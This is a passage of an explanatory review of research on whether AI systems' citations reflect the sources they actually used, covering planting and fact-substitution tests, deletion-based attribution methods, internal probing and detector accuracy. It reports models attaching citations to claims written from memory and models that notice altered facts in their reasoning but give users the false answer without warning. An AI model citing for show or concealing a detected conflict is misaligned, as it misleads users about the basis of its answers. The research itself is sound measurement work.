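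An agent's conclusions can also change when its sources don't. Sharma and Suchdev asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet, with special attention to growth in some runs and to resilience in others. Of the 24 reports with such a request, 21 took the requested focus, but neither agent's cited pages differed detectably between the conditions. With only six runs per condition, the study could have missed small differences. Still, readers can clearly learn little from a list of cited pages about how an agent reached its judgement.

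### Why a slip looks like decoration

A researcher's note might correctly credit a sales figure to a company's annual report, but the orchestrator copies the figure and cites a news article about the company by mistake. In another run, the orchestrator might make up the same figure and cite the same article because it mentions the company. The reader sees the same sentence and link both times, and the article doesn't support the figure, but only the second citation was added for show.

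Logs can help show whether the orchestrator mixed up its sources or made up a figure. If it mixed up the sources, its inputs contain the figure with the right citation, and the method of Hirsch and colleagues would label the error "insufficient citations". If it made up the figure, the inputs don't contain it, and the label would be "hallucination". Zhan and colleagues similarly distinguish misattribution, where another retrieved page supports the claim, from fabrication, where none does. Misattribution accounted for between a third and two thirds of the unsupported claims, depending on the agent, so many bad citations may be slips. But a model can also write a figure from memory when one of its inputs happens to contain it, then add a convenient link, and the log would look the same.

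Even correct copying can produce a misleading citation. Ouilhet Olmos (2026), in *The Interface Is Downstream*, examined 33 citations by Alicia, a personal agent that searches its owner's notes. In 20 of them, Alicia had read only a summary it had written earlier, but cited a source named in the summary instead of the summary itself. A reviewer checked excerpts from 15 of those sources and found that two fully supported the claim, seven partly supported it and six didn't support it. Like references copied from another paper's list, Alicia's citations didn't show what it had read. A secondary citation in science at least names the review that the author read. The study covered one agent and used one reviewer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

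Outsiders usually can't make these distinctions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. Even detailed logs usually record the queries and retrieved papers but not which evidence led to which claim, according to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026).

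## Testing use by editing the sources

Even without detailed logs, an experimenter can test whether a model used its sources by editing them and asking the question again. One kind of edit, planting, tests how the model chooses its citations. The experimenter adds words from the model's answer to a passage the model did not cite and checks whether the citation moves. Another kind, value substitution, tests where the answer comes from. The experimenter changes a fact in every passage that contains it and checks whether the answer changes.

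### Planting words in an uncited passage

Wallat and colleagues devised the planting test and ran it on Command R+. In one case, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films and cited two documents for his name. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, put it alongside the original documents and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the Nixon passage as well.

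They planted words in three kinds of passage and counted only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

| Where they planted the words | Statement reappeared | Model cited the planted passage for it |
|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for some other question | 936 of 1,344 cases | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had labelled relevant but not cited | 476 of 702 cases | 273 (57%) |
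| A passage the model had cited for a different statement | 525 of 829 cases | 290 (55%) |

Discarding the other cases makes sense, because a statement that has disappeared has no citations to compare, but it also raises the rates. If the discarded cases counted as failures to cite the planted passage, the 57% would fall to 39%.

The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", which is misleading. The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited after an edit designed to make it cite them. Passages in an ordinary search don't contain planted words, so the figure shows how easily a matching phrase can attract a citation, not how many everyday citations are unfaithful.

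The difference between 12% and 57% also suggests that the model does more than match words. It is much more likely to cite a passage on the right subject, and adding the answer to such a passage may come close to making it a real source. If someone adds "Carl Weathers" to a paragraph about Apollo Creed, a reader could reasonably assume that Weathers played him.

Wallat and colleagues checked for this by giving the model only the planted passage. In the "relevant but not cited" group, the model reproduced its statement in 57 of 273 cases (21%), compared with 111 of 273 (41%) when given the documents it had originally cited. So most planted passages were not enough to produce the statement. The check is rough, though, because 41% is low for documents that were supposedly the source.

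### The control

Some passages would have earned a citation without any planted words. In September 2026 Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which the model sees the same passages without the planted words. The effect of planting is the difference between the two runs:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and added them to another passage.

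One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon in which the Joker appears. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger passage was still there.

The table shows the attributable rate on four sets of questions. The first three use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses text from the web.

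| Question set | Planted in a retrieved but uncited passage | Planted in a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The control rate for retrieved but uncited passages has to be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original text exactly, and the model always chose the most likely next token, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for the claim. Passages from other questions needed new runs, and their control rate across four models was 0.2% (17 of 7,625 cases).

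The control matters most when the experimenter plants words in a passage the model has already cited for another sentence. If citing that passage anywhere in the new answer counts as a success, the model "followed" the planted words 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the question set. But without planted words it cited those passages 100% of the time, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected only passages it cited. On Natural Questions, the model cited 58 of 69 passages (84%) with planted words and all 69 without them, so the attributable rate is −16 percentage points. Planting words changed a few answers enough that the model dropped its original citation.

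When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had taken the words from, the control rate fell to almost zero and the attributable rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also looked for the citation at the matching statement, so this artefact doesn't explain their 55%.

Khan and Bhuyan summarise their results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but the three combined give 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. Like the 57%, this figure measures the rate of response to planted words, not the rate of unfaithful citations in ordinary use.

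Both teams used Natural Questions and planted words in relevant but uncited passages, but one got 57% with Command R+ and the other got 14% with Qwen2.5-7B. Their rules also differed. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the planted passage to the others, as it did with Nixon's speech. Qwen2.5-7B could cite only one passage, so the planted one had to replace the original. Khan and Bhuyan also kept cases in which the answer's wording had changed.

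### What a moved citation shows

The Joker case shows that four matching words can determine which passage the model cites. This is consistent with the word-matching that van Dort and Heuss found inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also compared two runs of each question, but replaced the whole supporting document with an irrelevant one of similar structure.

In this case, the model may have read Ledger's name in the article about him, written the sentence, and then chosen a citation by matching words. The answer would then have come from a retrieved source and only the link would be wrong, so the case doesn't show that the model answered from memory. Both papers call a moved citation post-rationalised, but that term implies that the model settled on its claim without the source, which planting doesn't test.

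Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the cartoon passage could also count as following instructions. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the edit the cartoon passage did contain the words of the claim. They did not check any of the moved citations by hand to see how often this interpretation fits. They always added the words at the end of a passage, so the position may also have had an effect.

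A citation that stays the same also doesn't prove that the model used the source. A model could pass the planting test every time by answering entirely from memory, carefully comparing its answer with each passage, and citing the one that supports it.

### Changing a fact in every passage

Abbas and colleagues tested whether the model's answer, rather than its citation, depended on the retrieved passages. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, they counted the claim as coming from the passages. If it gave the original number, which was no longer in the passages, they counted the claim as coming from memory. They excluded cases where the answer contained neither number.

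When researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967 in the sources, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The answer was absurd but faithful to the sources. When they changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model cited three passages but gave the correct year, 1977, so its answer was not faithful to the sources.

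They ran the test on six open models from 2024, with 800 questions for each and five passages per question.

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
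| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages, so readers can't tell the two kinds of claim apart by whether they have a citation. Larger Qwen models tend to make claims from memory at a higher rate, probably because they know more. Size doesn't explain all of the variation, though, since Llama-3.1-8B has about as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B and nearly twice the rate.

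These percentages cover only the cases the test could decide. About 70% of the answers contained a number that Abbas and colleagues could change. On two other question sets, which ask for long explanations or lists, only 17% and 22% did. Qwen2.5-7B's rates there were 4.5% and 2.4%, but they rest on four and three claims. Nobody knows whether claims without numbers, such as explanations of why something happened, come from memory more or less often than claims with numbers.

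### Leaks and implausible edits

Abbas and colleagues first got much higher rates because they had changed the number in each passage's text but not in its title. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" now gave the year as 2029, a model could still read 2016 in the title, and the test would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory. They discovered the mistake when people judged 97 cases without seeing the automatic labels and disagreed with 18 of those labels, 15 of them because of the unchanged titles.

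They then changed the titles too, and excluded questions that contained the original number.

| Model | Question set | Rate with titles edited | Rate with titles unedited | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA (main set) | 15.7% | 22.3% | 1.4 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% | 1.9 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 (explanations) | 4.5% | 14.7% | 3.3 times |
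| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI (lists) | 2.4% | 16.2% | 6.8 times |

They describe the error as roughly doubling the rate, which is about right for the main set but far too low for the lists.

The rate also rose with the size of the change. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved a date by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at their usual distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model is right to reject a page that dates the iPhone to the nineteenth century, and its refusal is little evidence of whether it would have used an accurate page. They therefore say they are measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, and consider the smallest changes the best approximation to ordinary use.

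Awkward edits can have a similar effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two older studies with very different results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in existing passages, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written around the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that a swapped name clashes with the rest of the passage, which still describes the original person. That seems likely, but the studies also used different models.

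Experimenters can check their edits before testing. *FIDES* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicts between memory and retrieved text, kept only items where the model could answer the question without any passages and the edited passage clearly contradicted that answer. Of the rejected items, 38% failed because the model didn't know the answer well enough, 24% because the text read badly and 18% because the contradiction was unclear. Keeping only facts the model knows also changes what the results mean, since a model can't follow its memory on a fact it never learned.

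The prompt also affects the result. When Abbas and colleagues added worked examples of cited answers to their prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four. The number of passages made no detectable difference. Rates from different substitution tests are therefore hard to compare unless the tests used the same prompt and the same size of edit.

### Models that notice the change

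Some models report the altered fact but flag it as a possible error. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B when the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired, after changing the year in the source to 2029. It answered December 20, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, this model gave both the false number and the one it had learned in training, and questioned the source. Llama-3.1-8B did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never. Most of the dates Qwen2.5-14B questioned were ordinary past years, so it wasn't only questioning future dates.

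Such an answer doesn't fit either category well. Abbas and colleagues count it as coming from the passages, because the model reports the false number. Leaving these cases out would raise Qwen2.5-14B's rate of claims from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Human judges tended to attribute these answers to memory instead. Three people labelled 120 of this model's answers, and their majority label matched the automatic one 83% of the time. In 15 of the 20 disagreements, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the judges chose memory.

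Newer models also detect altered facts but often don't tell the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote documents arguing for wrong answers to health, psychology and economics questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. In a multiple-choice test that also included two older sets of questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict, and GPT-5.4 mentioned one most often. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the answer the user would see.

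In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a document, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible. This is a problem for substitution tests because a small, believable change best imitates ordinary use but is also the kind models are least likely to flag. When a model repeats a false number, the experimenter can't tell whether it failed to detect the conflict or detected it without reporting it.

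### Tests on frontier models

The citation results from the planting and substitution tests come from models released in 2024. Related tests on newer models mostly measure which answer the model gives, not what it cites.

Jeripity Venkata placed a single false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models may not have known some of the more obscure facts, but even for the most popular third of the subjects, four of the five models followed the sentence at least 94% of the time. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, at 72%. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence less often, about 85% and 84% of the time, when they had given their own answer before seeing it.

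Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested search agents in a setting closer to everyday use. The agents wrote their own queries and searched the live web, while another model rewrote the results to contain a false answer. For a question about Germany's chancellor, for example, the results might name former chancellor Olaf Scholz. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible false answers about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the rate was 33.3% to 40.0%.

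In the remaining 60% or so of cases, the agent did not necessarily answer from memory. It may have reported both versions or declined to answer. Even so, these agents resisted false text far more often than the models in Jeripity Venkata's test, probably because of the set-up. A lone sentence followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, so it is sensible to answer from the sentence. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time.

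Yang and colleagues also tested 14 other models, mostly smaller or open ones, and varied the kind of false answer. On average, these models adopted 68.0% of plausible answers, 36.9% of answers with an invented name or an implausible number, and 12.6% of answers taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" when asked for the chancellor's name. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II instead after seeing altered search results. In the reasoning that was available, agents sometimes questioned the search result and even stated the correct answer, but they still gave the user the false one, usually without a warning.

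Neither study measured whether the answers from memory had citations. In Abbas and colleagues' larger models, nearly all such answers did. Testing this on a current search agent would require recording its links before and after the edit. Luo and colleagues measured whether a reader can tell what came from the document and what the model added. This was generally harder with more formal documents.

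### When memory and source agree

Substitution creates a conflict between the model's memory and its sources. In an ordinary search the two usually agree, and then the answer can be overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Either one alone would have burned the house down, so asking what would have happened without each cause would suggest that neither was responsible.

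Suppose someone asks a model when Apple released the first iPhone. A retrieved page gives the year as 2007, and the model would also say 2007 from memory. If an experimenter removes the page, the answer stays the same, so the page seems to have been unused. If the experimenter instead changes the year on the page to 1967 and the model writes 1967, the page seems to have been used. These results conflict, but both are correct, because removing the page tests whether the model needs it for the answer, while changing the year tests whether the model follows what the page says.

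This is common. Abbas and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B their questions without any passages, which shows how many of its claims it could have produced from memory.

| | Followed the edited passages | Kept the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Could give the number without passages (220 claims) | 191 | 29 |
| Could not (205 claims) | 199 | 6 |

Only the 199 claims in the bottom left, 47% of the total, clearly depended on the passages. For the 191 above them, the model had the number in memory but wrote the false one when the passages contradicted it. This shows that the passages prevailed in a conflict, but not whether they produced the original answer, because the model may well answer from memory when the passages agree with it and switch to them only when they disagree.

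The 29 claims on the right are uncertain for the opposite reason. The model may have used the accurate page the first time and then rejected the altered one because the new date looked wrong. In the other six, it kept a number it had failed to give without passages, so the edited text may still have contained clues. The 8.2% rate for this model may therefore overstate or understate how often it answers from memory in an ordinary search.

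Methods that score each passage by removing it and measuring the effect on the answer have the same difficulty. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that correctly says a command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. The page supports the model's answer, but its score may be close to zero if the model already knows the command. A low score can therefore mean either that the page was irrelevant or that it was relevant but the model already knew the information.

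They tried to separate these possibilities by training three open models on one set of texts, then giving them passages from those texts and from others the models had not been trained on. Four scoring methods were tested on identifying which passages the model had already learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect score would have shown only what the model had learned, not whether it used its memory or the passage in a particular answer.

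Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the source of a model's answers. When the model could have answered from either its memory or the passage alone, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Nobody can check these attributions, because either source would have led to the same answer. The figure is close to the 87% of claims (191 of 220) that followed the edited passages in Abbas and colleagues' test, but the agreement may be a coincidence.

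Some readers may only need to know that the answer would have changed if the page had said something else. The 191 claims meet that standard because the page influenced what the model wrote, even if the model already knew the answer. But the same sensitivity makes a model repeat a page's mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-7B passed the iPhone test by repeating the wrong date from the page.

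## Detecting use without changing the facts

Value substitution works only when an answer contains a number to change. Other methods leave the facts alone and instead delete passages, compare probabilities or examine the model's internal states. Most of them use the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next token. An experimenter can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a finished sentence to calculate how likely the model was to write it, then repeat the calculation with different documents in the prompt.

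### Deleting one passage at a time

The simplest method deletes a passage and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write this leave-one-out score for passage i as

score(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

where R is the answer, Q the question and C the full set of passages. A high score means that the answer depended on the passage.

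The score breaks down when passages repeat each other. Suppose passages A and B both say that Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and the model answers "2007" with these (invented) probabilities:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "2007" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| B only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

With natural logarithms, each passage scores log 0.95 − log 0.94 ≈ 0.01, so neither seems to matter. Deleting both gives a score of 1.15, because together they tripled the probability of the answer. So a passage can score near zero because it was irrelevant, because the model already knew the answer, or because another passage repeats it.

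*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same problem with deleting agents instead of passages. In one case with overlapping agents, a reference calculation put the contributions of three roles at 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out put them at 0, 8 and 0.

A fairer score averages a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. This average is called the Shapley value, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies it to retrieved documents. In the iPhone example, A and B would each get 0.58, half of their joint effect. But calculating it exactly requires the answer's probability for every combination of passages, which is 64 for six passages and over a million for twenty.

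Even leave-one-out requires one run of the model per passage, plus one with all of them. Liu and colleagues made it more than 300 times faster by reusing computations, scoring whole paragraphs before individual sentences, and using a small model in place of a large one from the same family. The small model's scores correlated well with the large one's. But the small model has learned fewer facts, so its answer may depend on a passage that the large model doesn't need.

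### ContextCite: random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sentences at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep or delete each sentence of the documents at random, with equal chances.
2. Calculate the probability p of the original answer with the sentences that remain, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
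4. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted probability by adding up a weight for each sentence that was kept.

The weights are the scores. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most of them to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from documents containing 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 runs to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer.

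Random deletion works better when a fact is repeated, because some runs delete both copies. In the iPhone example, an ordinary linear fit would give A and B equal weights of about 1.9. The advantage shrinks with more copies. If five sentences state the same fact, only one run in 32 will delete them all.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the top-ranked sentences. This lowered the answer's probability more than deleting sentences chosen by other methods. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a predictor to estimate the effects of deletions from attention weights, so each new answer needs little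 extra computation.

### SelfCite: necessity and sufficiency

ContextCite ignores the model's own citations, while Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score them. Let r be a statement and E the sentences cited for it. Then

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Necessity is high if deleting the cited sentences makes the statement much less likely. Sufficiency is high if the statement stays likely when the model has only the cited sentences. Adding the two gives

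reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

In the iPhone example, citing only A earns log 0.94 − log 0.94 = 0, even though A fully supports the date. Citing both A and B earns 1.15. The reward therefore favours citing every copy of a fact, which a reader may not need.

Chuang and colleagues had a model sample ten alternative citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward. On a benchmark of long documents, this raised the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations gave 77.9, and doing both gave 79.1. They had to balance the length of citations in the training examples, because otherwise the model learned to cite more text and its precision fell.

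GPT-4o calculated these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the gains mean that the citations support the statements better. Sampling new citations leaves the statement unchanged, so it can't change where the statement came from. If the model wrote the statement from memory, the method still picks the citation with the highest reward.

However, deletion often finds supporting sentences. The citations ContextCite chose for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.9 on the benchmark, while those the model wrote when prompted scored 19.7.

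### Comparing probabilities with and without the documents

Another approach removes all the documents and measures how the probability of a particular word changes:

contrast(v) = log p(v | Q, C) − log p(v | Q)

Here v is the word in question, such as a year. If the probability of "2007" is 0.90 without documents and 0.95 with them, the contrast is 0.05, and the model may well have answered from memory. If the probability of a more obscure date rises from 0.02 to 0.95, the contrast is 3.9, so the documents probably supplied it.

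*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes MIRAGE, which makes this kind of comparison for every token in an answer. It then takes the tokens that changed most and uses the model's internals to trace them to particular passages.

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deletes one sentence at a time and compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model wrote. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from zero, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to log 2. The sentence whose deletion produces the largest total divergence counts as the main source. This method improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average over earlier ones. A choice counted as accurate if the datasets' creators had marked that sentence as evidence, so this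 also tests whether a sentence supports the answer more than whether the model used it.

### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues tested whether such scores can identify claims from memory. They used the claims they had already labelled by value substitution.

They compared the methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen claim from memory than to a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

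| Method | Average AUROC | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence with and without passages, at the disputed word | 0.79 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Change in uncertainty with and without passages, at the disputed word | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
| ConSens, which makes a similar comparison over the text as a whole | 0.70 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Change in the sentence's probability with and without passages | 0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
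| Sufficiency | 0.67 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Leave-one-out, two versions | 0.61 and 0.62 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Necessity | 0.59 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Support checker | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
| TrustMargin, which weighs memory against retrieved evidence | 0.46 | 0.38–0.53 |

The two methods that used only the disputed word did best. A sentence has about a dozen tokens, and only one carries the disputed value, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the signal. Including a model with only six claims from memory slightly inflates the averages for these two methods. Without that model, both fall to about 0.77.

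Deleting passages worked less well, for the reason the iPhone example shows. Abbas and colleagues wrote their own versions of the methods in the table but ran ContextCite separately as published, on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.51 (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.61). Cohen-Wang and colleagues had expected ContextCite to reveal when a statement came from memory, because it would attribute the statement to none of the sources. ContextCite predicts the effects of deletions well, but on these claims its predictions didn't reveal where the answer came from.

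### Why support checkers failed

The support checkers were small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tried four of them, and none was reliably better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check.

That is a good reason to expect failure in ordinary use, when memory and source agree, but it doesn't explain the result of this test, in which the passages had been edited to contradict memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from passages. Searching the cited passages for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Yet the main checker gave the claims from memory a higher average support score (0.33 against 0.21), so it must have missed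 the changed numbers.

A stronger AI judge would probably notice them, but when the passages are unedited, a correct but unused citation looks the same as a faithful one.

### Why the best detector can't flag individual citations

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 raises many false alarms when few claims come from memory. Of 1,000 claims from Qwen2.5-7B, about 82 would come from memory. Such a detector could plausibly catch 40% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the others. It would then flag 33 claims correctly and 92 incorrectly, so only 26% of its warnings would be right.

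Abbas and colleagues work out when flagging is worthwhile. If missing a claim from memory is c times as bad as flagging a sound citation, then the share of correct flags must exceed

1 / (1 + c).

If a false alarm is as bad as missing a claim from memory, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are correct. At most 45% were correct for any model, so flagging did more harm than good. But a false alarm may only take a reader the time to check a link. If missing a claim from memory is three times as bad, only more than 25% of flags must be correct. Under that weighting, flagging reduced the total harm from mistakes by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% for Llama-3.1-8B. It didn't help for the other three models.

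These results also depend on telling the detector which word to examine. When it had to check every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

The more basic problem is that the detector measures whether the model could produce a claim without passages, not what it used to produce the claim. The AUROC was only 0.65 for claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages, compared with 0.81 for the rest. Yet a detector is most needed for the first group, because it includes most of the model's claims from memory.

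The scores also can't easily replace value substitution for estimating the overall share of claims that come from memory. Abbas and colleagues tried to estimate it from the distribution of scores, but the results were unstable. Even with 150 labelled claims, the error was about 4 percentage points, about half of Qwen2.5-7B's measured rate of 8.2%.

### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation marker. They gave it each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with a random sentence of the same structure. In one example, the document says "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for Uganda's capital. Once the model has written "Kampala", it can either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket.

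They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. The score for each patch is

(patched preference − preference with the random document) / (preference with the supporting document − preference with the random document).

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

The process begins in the model's earliest layer, which strengthens the representation of "Uganda" in the document. The model then carries this information to the same name in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but copying the internal state at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. That state seems to mark the name as one that also appears in the document.

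Many components in the middle layers then contribute to the decision to cite. Disrupting one of them, an attention head that passes information between words, removed over 60% of the preference for citing. But restoring any single component typically recovered only 10% to 30% of that preference, so the model seems to need several signals at once before it cites.

To confirm that these components control citations, van Dort and Heuss strengthened or weakened them. Making them 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening a related set removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On questions that required several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

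It was easy to change citations without changing answers, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. But van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the processes overlap. The documents were also so simple that a matching name almost always meant the document contained the answer, so matching names was a sensible rule. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

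In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) used internal signals to detect citations that don't support their claims in long reports by two Llama models. They measured the model's attention, which reads from the documents, separately from its feed-forward layers, which are thought to supply stored knowledge. Supported citations came with more feed-forward activity than unsupported ones, perhaps because the model's stored knowledge agreed with the documents. Strong recall of stored knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored the source. For the 8B model, their best detector had an AUROC of 0.74, but only a third of the citations it flagged were unsupported.

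### What access each method requires

| Method | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Support checker | The claim and its source | One check per source |
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities of a given answer | One run per passage, plus one |
| ContextCite | Probabilities of a given answer | 32–256 runs |
| SelfCite reward | Probabilities of a given statement | Two runs per proposed citation |
| Contrast with and without documents | Token probabilities | Two runs |
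| MIRAGE | Model weights | Two runs, plus one backward pass to trace influence |
| FACTUM | Internal states | Reads them as the model writes |
| Activation patching | Model weights and internal states | Many runs |

Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models don't provide the probabilities their detector needs. Outside auditors can therefore use most of these methods only on open models, while the companies that run closed models could use all of them.

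An outsider can still try a cruder version by asking the question without any documents and checking whether the model gives the same answer. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, the models reproduced 33% to 84% of the claims that had come from memory and 10% to 60% of those that had come from passages. The rate was higher for claims from memory in every model, but a matching answer shows only that the model could have given that answer without the source.

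## Whether people and AI judges reward unsupported citations

In preference training, a person or AI judge picks the better of two answers. The judge usually sees only the text and its links, and may not open the links. If judges prefer answers with more citations whether or not the sources support the claims, their choices reward citations added for show.

### Votes in Search Arena

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations on a public website between 18 March and 8 May 2025. A visitor asked a question, two anonymous search-augmented models answered it, and the visitor could vote for one of the answers. The 11,650 visitors came from 136 countries and cast 12,652 votes on 13 models. Only about a fifth of their requests were for a simple fact, and the rest were for things like analysis, recommendations or explanations.

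Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. It gives each AI model a strength s, and the probability that model A's answer beats model B's is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Two equally strong models each win half the time. To find out what else goes with winning, the researchers added features of the two answers:

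P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx)).

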